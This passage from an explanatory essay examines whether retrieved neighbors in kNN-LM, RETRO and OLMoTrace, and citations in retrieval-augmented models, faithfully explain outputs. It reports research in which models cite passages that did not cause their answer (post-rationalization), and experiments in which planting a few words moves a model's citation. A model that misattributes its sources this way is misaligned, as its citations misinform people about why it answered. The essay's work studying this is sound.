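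A list of a kNN-LM's neighbors with their next words and weights is a faithful record of the vote, but the model doesn't use the text of the stored contexts during prediction. If a reader sees the Mahler sentence and concludes that the model predicted "Carmen" because both texts are about opera, that explanation is plausible, but it comes from the reader and may not be faithful to how the model made the prediction.

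*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to language models that answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. It defines a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany using only what it learned in training, then retrieves a passage to cite. The passage may fully support the answer without having affected it. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

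A kNN-LM neighbor can have the opposite fault. The Mahler sentence affected the prediction, but it doesn't support the statement that Gauthier made her debut in *Carmen*, so it wouldn't meet their definition either.

### The case for showing neighbors as reasons

Borgeaud and colleagues argue that retrieval makes a model's output easier to interpret because people can look at the neighbors and change them. If some stored passages lead to toxic output, for example, the developers can remove them without retraining the model.

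One example in the RETRO paper begins "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers. They build". With retrieval off, RETRO soon moved on to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos. With retrieval on, it stayed on the subject of beavers and used many of the same phrases as the retrieved passages. It also wrote that beavers gnaw at rocks. One of the passages describes beavers picking up rocks and gnawing at trees, so a reader who sees that passage can spot the mistake and its likely origin. The passage is useful to the reader here even if it isn't a good reason for what RETRO wrote.

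When the task is to recall a fixed text, matching wording is the right basis for choosing a passage, because the words that led to its selection are also good evidence for the next word. Borgeaud and colleagues gave RETRO the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Without retrieval, it generated a dialogue in which Francisco keeps repeating "Approach me not". With retrieval, it found two copies of the play and continued the scene with only a few mistakes. A passage about castles and sentries that shared the play's subject but not its wording would have been useless. The same holds for recalling a formula, a legal phrase or the digits of π.

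Even so, a match in wording can't always settle whether a quotation is correct. One of Francisco's lines is "Bernardo has my place" in one of the two copies of *Hamlet* and "Bernardo hath my place" in the other. RETRO wrote "hath". To find out which is right, a reader would need to know which edition each copy came from.

### The case against

For most predictions there is no fixed text to recall, and a reader may see shared meaning where the search found only a shared phrase. Highlighting the words that the query and the neighbor have in common would help, but it can also mislead, because the match may not have depended on those words.

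Another objection is that an irrelevant neighbor can produce a right answer, as the mathematics textbooks did in Geng and colleagues' sentiment example. This is a reason against describing the neighbor as evidence, but it is also a reason to display it. Someone who sees that passages about theorems decided whether a film review was positive can tell that the answer was right by luck, whereas the answer alone would have suggested that the model understood the review.

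The number of neighbors is a more practical problem, because a reader can look at only a few of the 1,024. In the Anzac Day example, one neighbor has nearly all the weight, so showing it is enough. In the mushroom example, the four printed neighbors together have less than 11% of the weight. Geng and colleagues used up to 2,048 neighbors and temperatures of 5 or 10, which spread the weight further. If all 2,048 had equal weight, the three neighbors printed for each question would have 0.15% of the total. A display can address this by giving the total weight of the passages it shows and the total weight for each candidate word.

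These objections apply when someone uses the text of a few neighbors to explain the search or justify the answer. They don't affect the claim that a kNN-LM's neighbors help cause its output.

### Tests that would tell the senses apart

To find out what the search responds to, researchers can change the query and see whether the neighbors change. For a kNN-LM, the change is easy to measure. If a neighbor has weight wᵢ before the edit and wᵢ′ after it, and a weight of 0 when the search doesn't return it, the share of the vote that stays in place is

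$$R=\sum_i \min(w_i,\,w_i')$$

R is 1 if the neighbors and their weights stay the same, and 0 if the new neighbors are all different. Suppose that after an edit, the three weights in the worked "Carmen" example change from 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, and a new neighbor gets the remaining 0.40. R is then about 0.59. Even a trivial edit, such as adding a comma, will lower R a little, so researchers should measure that effect first.

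| Test | If the original neighbors keep their weight | If they lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the query but keep its meaning | The search didn't need the exact wording | The search depended on the wording |
| Change one name and keep the other words | The search didn't need the name | The search depended on the name |
| Remove a shared phrase from the stored context and recompute its key | The search didn't need the phrase | The search depended on the phrase |

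Each of these edits may also change which word is likely to come next, and that strongly affects hidden states. Researchers should therefore record the model's own next-word probabilities before and after the edit, and analyze separately the cases where they hardly change. If a paraphrase replaces the neighbors in those cases, the wording itself must have mattered. Removing a shared phrase needs a further control, in which researchers instead delete an equal number of words that the two texts don't share. If that moves the stored context just as far from the query, the shared phrase had no special role.

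A fourth test compares each neighbor with randomly chosen stored contexts, without editing the query or the neighbor. Researchers choose contexts that share as many words with the query as the neighbor does, with the shared words equally rare, and compare their distances from the query. If the random contexts are about as close as the real neighbors, word overlap is enough to explain the selection. If the real neighbors are much closer, the search is using something else, which might be word order, grammar, subject or the expected next word.

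Changing "largest" to "smallest" in the supermarket question would also test whether a neighbor is evidence for the answer. If "Supermarket giant" raises the probability of "Asda" equally in both versions, it can't be evidence that "Asda" is correct in both.

Published experiments on the two models cover only parts of this list. Drozdov and colleagues removed long shared sequences by deleting stored entries instead of editing the contexts and recomputing the keys. The researchers who compared close and random neighbors in tests of grammar didn't match the two groups for shared words. Those who studied RETRO sorted predictions by overlap or changed the passages used in training. In these experiments, no one reworded a query or changed a name in it to see which neighbors dropped out.

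How RETRO selects passages and how it uses them also need separate tests, because it retrieves passages by comparing BERT vectors and processes them with a different network. Researchers could reword a passage for the search but give RETRO the original, or do the reverse.

### Moving a citation with four words

The closest test of wording by itself comes from models that cite their passages. Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short piece of the answer, usually two to four tokens, into a passage the model hadn't cited for that statement, and asked again. When the new answer repeated the statement, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it had originally identified that passage as relevant but hadn't cited it, 55% if it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% if the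 passage was random.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and added a control with no planted words. The control matters most for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. The model cited all of these passages somewhere in its answer before the planting and 79% to 90% of them afterward, so without the control, the later rate could be mistaken for an effect of the planted words.

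In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

The table gives the percentage of statements for which the planted words moved the citation, after subtracting the control.

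| Questions | Words planted in a retrieved passage | Words planted in a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Four planted words therefore sometimes move a citation, but usually don't. The same number of planted words also had more effect in passages that the search had returned for the question. A model that responded only to the planted words would have followed them equally often in both columns, so the rest of the passage probably matters too. Its effect could still come from wording, since BM25 chose the retrieved passages for the words they share with the question.

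The planted words also carry meaning. A plot summary about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" nearly states the answer. A stricter test would plant words that match the answer but belong to a different claim. The experiment also tests how a model picks a citation. A kNN-LM never picks one, so the percentages don't apply to nearest-neighbor search.

### Whether neighbors help people predict a model

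If neighbors explain a model, people who see them should be better at predicting what it will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 trained undergraduates and two kinds of classifier. One predicted whether movie reviews were positive, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. One of the five kinds of explanation showed the prototype (a typical stored case) closest to the input.

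Their prototype model computes similarity with the same exponential of squared distance as a kNN-LM, but it assigns the class of the single closest prototype, so the example that people see determines the output.

In one test, participants saw an input, the model's output and the explanation, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. Prototypes raised their accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of about 63% without explanations. When participants predicted outputs for new inputs, prototypes made no clear difference (−2.6 points, give or take 9.6). For movie reviews alone, with both tests combined, the change was 3.7 points, also well within the margin of error.

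This evidence is modest, because only two of the study's 20 comparisons were statistically significant and we would expect about one by chance. The participants' ratings of an explanation also didn't predict how much it helped them, so asking people whether they find neighbors helpful isn't enough.

*Proto-lm* (2023) reports a clearer benefit for text. People reproduced more of a language model's classifications when they saw the model's own prototypes than when they saw random ones. But they saw prototypes for the same text they had to classify. Hase and Bansal had warned that such explanations can reveal the answer, so they tested people on inputs without explanations.

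### Whether neighbors help people catch mistakes

People also use explanations to decide when to reject a model's output. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with help from a model. Some explanations scored each feature's importance. Others showed two similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the correct label for each.

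Feature scores made people accept more of the model's wrong predictions, while the similar cases made them accept fewer. With the similar cases, people and model together also did better than either alone. The labels probably helped, since a person who sees that the model got a similar case wrong has a reason to doubt its prediction. The study was small, and 42% of the participants considered themselves experts in machine learning. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which example-based explanations did worse than feature scores.

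Other studies found that example-based explanations were persuasive and often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even wrong ones, according to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025).

The choice of examples may explain some of the disagreement. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 English speakers a model's classifications of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each classification came with three training images. One group saw the query's nearest neighbors, while the other saw images typical of the digit the model had chosen, even if they looked less like the query.

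People who saw the typical images rated the model's mistakes as less correct than people who saw the nearest neighbors did (2.49 and 2.83 on a scale from 1 to 5). The two groups rated its correct answers about equally (4.33 and 4.35). The nearest neighbor of a badly written digit may be badly written in the same way, which makes the mistake look reasonable.

In this experiment, the most helpful examples weren't the closest ones. A separate network made the predictions and the neighbors only explained them, so replacing the neighbors with typical images didn't hide the cause of any prediction. In a kNN-LM, the nearest neighbors cause the output, so a display that replaced them with more typical passages would be less faithful. Showing both, with separate labels, would be safer.

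All four user studies involved classification tasks with only a few possible answers. The results may not transfer to next-word prediction, which has tens of thousands.

### Choosing which examples to show

In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied how to choose a few examples from a large training set. Several methods estimate how strongly each training document influenced an output, and explanation systems often show the documents with the highest estimates. Schoenegger and Roth asked whether those documents are relevant to the output when people see only 1 to 25 of them.

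Their score uses gradients. The gradient of a text is the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. If G is the gradient of the output and the columns of A are the gradients of the chosen examples, the score is

$$\xi=\frac{\text{average of }\lVert G\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert G-At\rVert^2}$$

The weights t set how much of each example goes into the mixture. They can't be negative, and they must add up to 1. A score above 1 means that the mixture is closer to G than a vector of zeros is. The table gives scores for sets of ten examples, converted from the decibels in the paper.

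| How the ten examples were chosen | Score ξ |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated influence (a method called DataInf) | 0.005 |
| At random | 0.55 |
| Lowest estimated influence | 0.97 |
| Most word overlap, by BM25 | 167 |
| Word overlap, balanced against variety | Up to 1,000 |

The documents estimated to be most influential did far worse than random ones. Schoenegger and Roth explain that these documents are often outliers, which influence many outputs without being relevant to any particular one, and can also repeat one another.

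Requiring the weights to add up to 1 may exaggerate the difference. It prevents the mixture from shrinking, so examples with very large gradients produce large errors whatever direction the gradients point in. Examples with gradients near zero would score about 1 even though they provide no information, and the least influential documents scored roughly 1.

The high scores for BM25 suggest that training examples with similar wording would change the model in similar ways, but they don't show that those examples shaped this output. Schoenegger and Roth write that the examples may have had little or no influence in training, and that relevance is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. They used models with at most about a billion parameters and didn't test the examples on people.

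A kNN-LM's neighbors can also be copies of one another, and five copies of one news story could fill the whole list. A display could show one copy with the combined weight of all five and use the remaining space for neighbors that support a different word.

### What a verbatim match establishes

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches a language model's training data for wording that matches an answer the model has already written. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. For the largest of these models, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

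Using the same kind of index as *Infini-gram*, the system first finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. It then keeps those with the lowest product of token frequencies:

$$P(\text{span})=\prod_{t\in\text{span}}p(t)$$

If five tokens each make up 1% of the training text, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻¹⁰. For three tokens that each occur once in 100,000, the product is 10⁻¹⁵, so a short run of rare words can rank above a longer run of common ones. For an answer of 458 tokens, the system keeps 23 stretches. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, ranks them by BM25 overlap with the question and answer, and marks them as high, medium or low in relevance.

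In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the system displays web pages with the same words. A reader can open a page, read the surrounding text and judge whether the site is reliable. In another example, OLMo's solution to a competition problem includes the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, which also appears in its training data. The match doesn't show whether OLMo memorized that line or worked out the number as it would for a less common calculation.

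Liu and colleagues write that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the LM output", and that they aren't supporting evidence or citations. Elsewhere, they say the search relies on the heuristic that training examples with matching words are likely to be influential. The two statements are compatible, since a heuristic can guide a search without establishing a cause in any one case. But the warning is easy to overlook. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the system as enabling the "attribution of memorised content".

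OLMoTrace selects a document because it contains the same words as the answer, but we don't know whether the document affected the answer. With a kNN-LM, we know how much a neighbor affected the prediction, but not why the search selected it. Neither system checks whether the document supports the answer.

Exact matching also fails one of the tests described above, because it can miss the true source of a text when names in the text have been changed. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed identifiers, such as variable names, in pieces of code and tried to find the originals. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a method that compares sets of small fragments, because each new name broke the match into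 short runs that many other files also contain.

Where the matches fall in an answer matters too. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so it has fewer tokens to match. Still, someone who looked only at the matching text would learn little about where the judgment came from.

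### How to label a neighbor display

A label should describe the relation that the system has established between the passage and the output. In a kNN-LM, retrieved passages contribute numerically to the prediction, so an accurate heading for the "Carmen" example would be "Stored passages that contributed to this prediction". Below it, the display could show that the neighbors supplied 55% of the word's final probability and that the passages shown account for about half of the neighbors' total weight.

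| Stored context | Next word | Share of the final probability of "Carmen" |
|---|---|---|
| New operas that Mahler brought to a theatre | Carmen | 32% |
| Piano music on themes by Bizet | opera | 0% |
| Premieres at a London theatre | Carmen | 6% |

A note should add that the search compared vectors, so a passage may have been retrieved for reasons other than the words and subjects it shares with the query. The display can still highlight shared words if it labels them "words in common" rather than "reason for the match". Following Chen and colleagues, the display could also show what the language model alone would have predicted after each stored context, which would warn readers about contexts where the model tends to predict wrongly.

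"Passages the model read" is an accurate heading for RETRO. "Passages that influenced this text" would require an experiment that removed or changed the passages. For OLMoTrace, the heading should be something like "Training documents with the same wording".

None of these systems should label a passage "evidence" or a "source" for a claim until a person or a separate program has checked that the passage supports the claim. The Mahler sentence would fail that check, but the display should still include it because it supplied almost a third of the probability.
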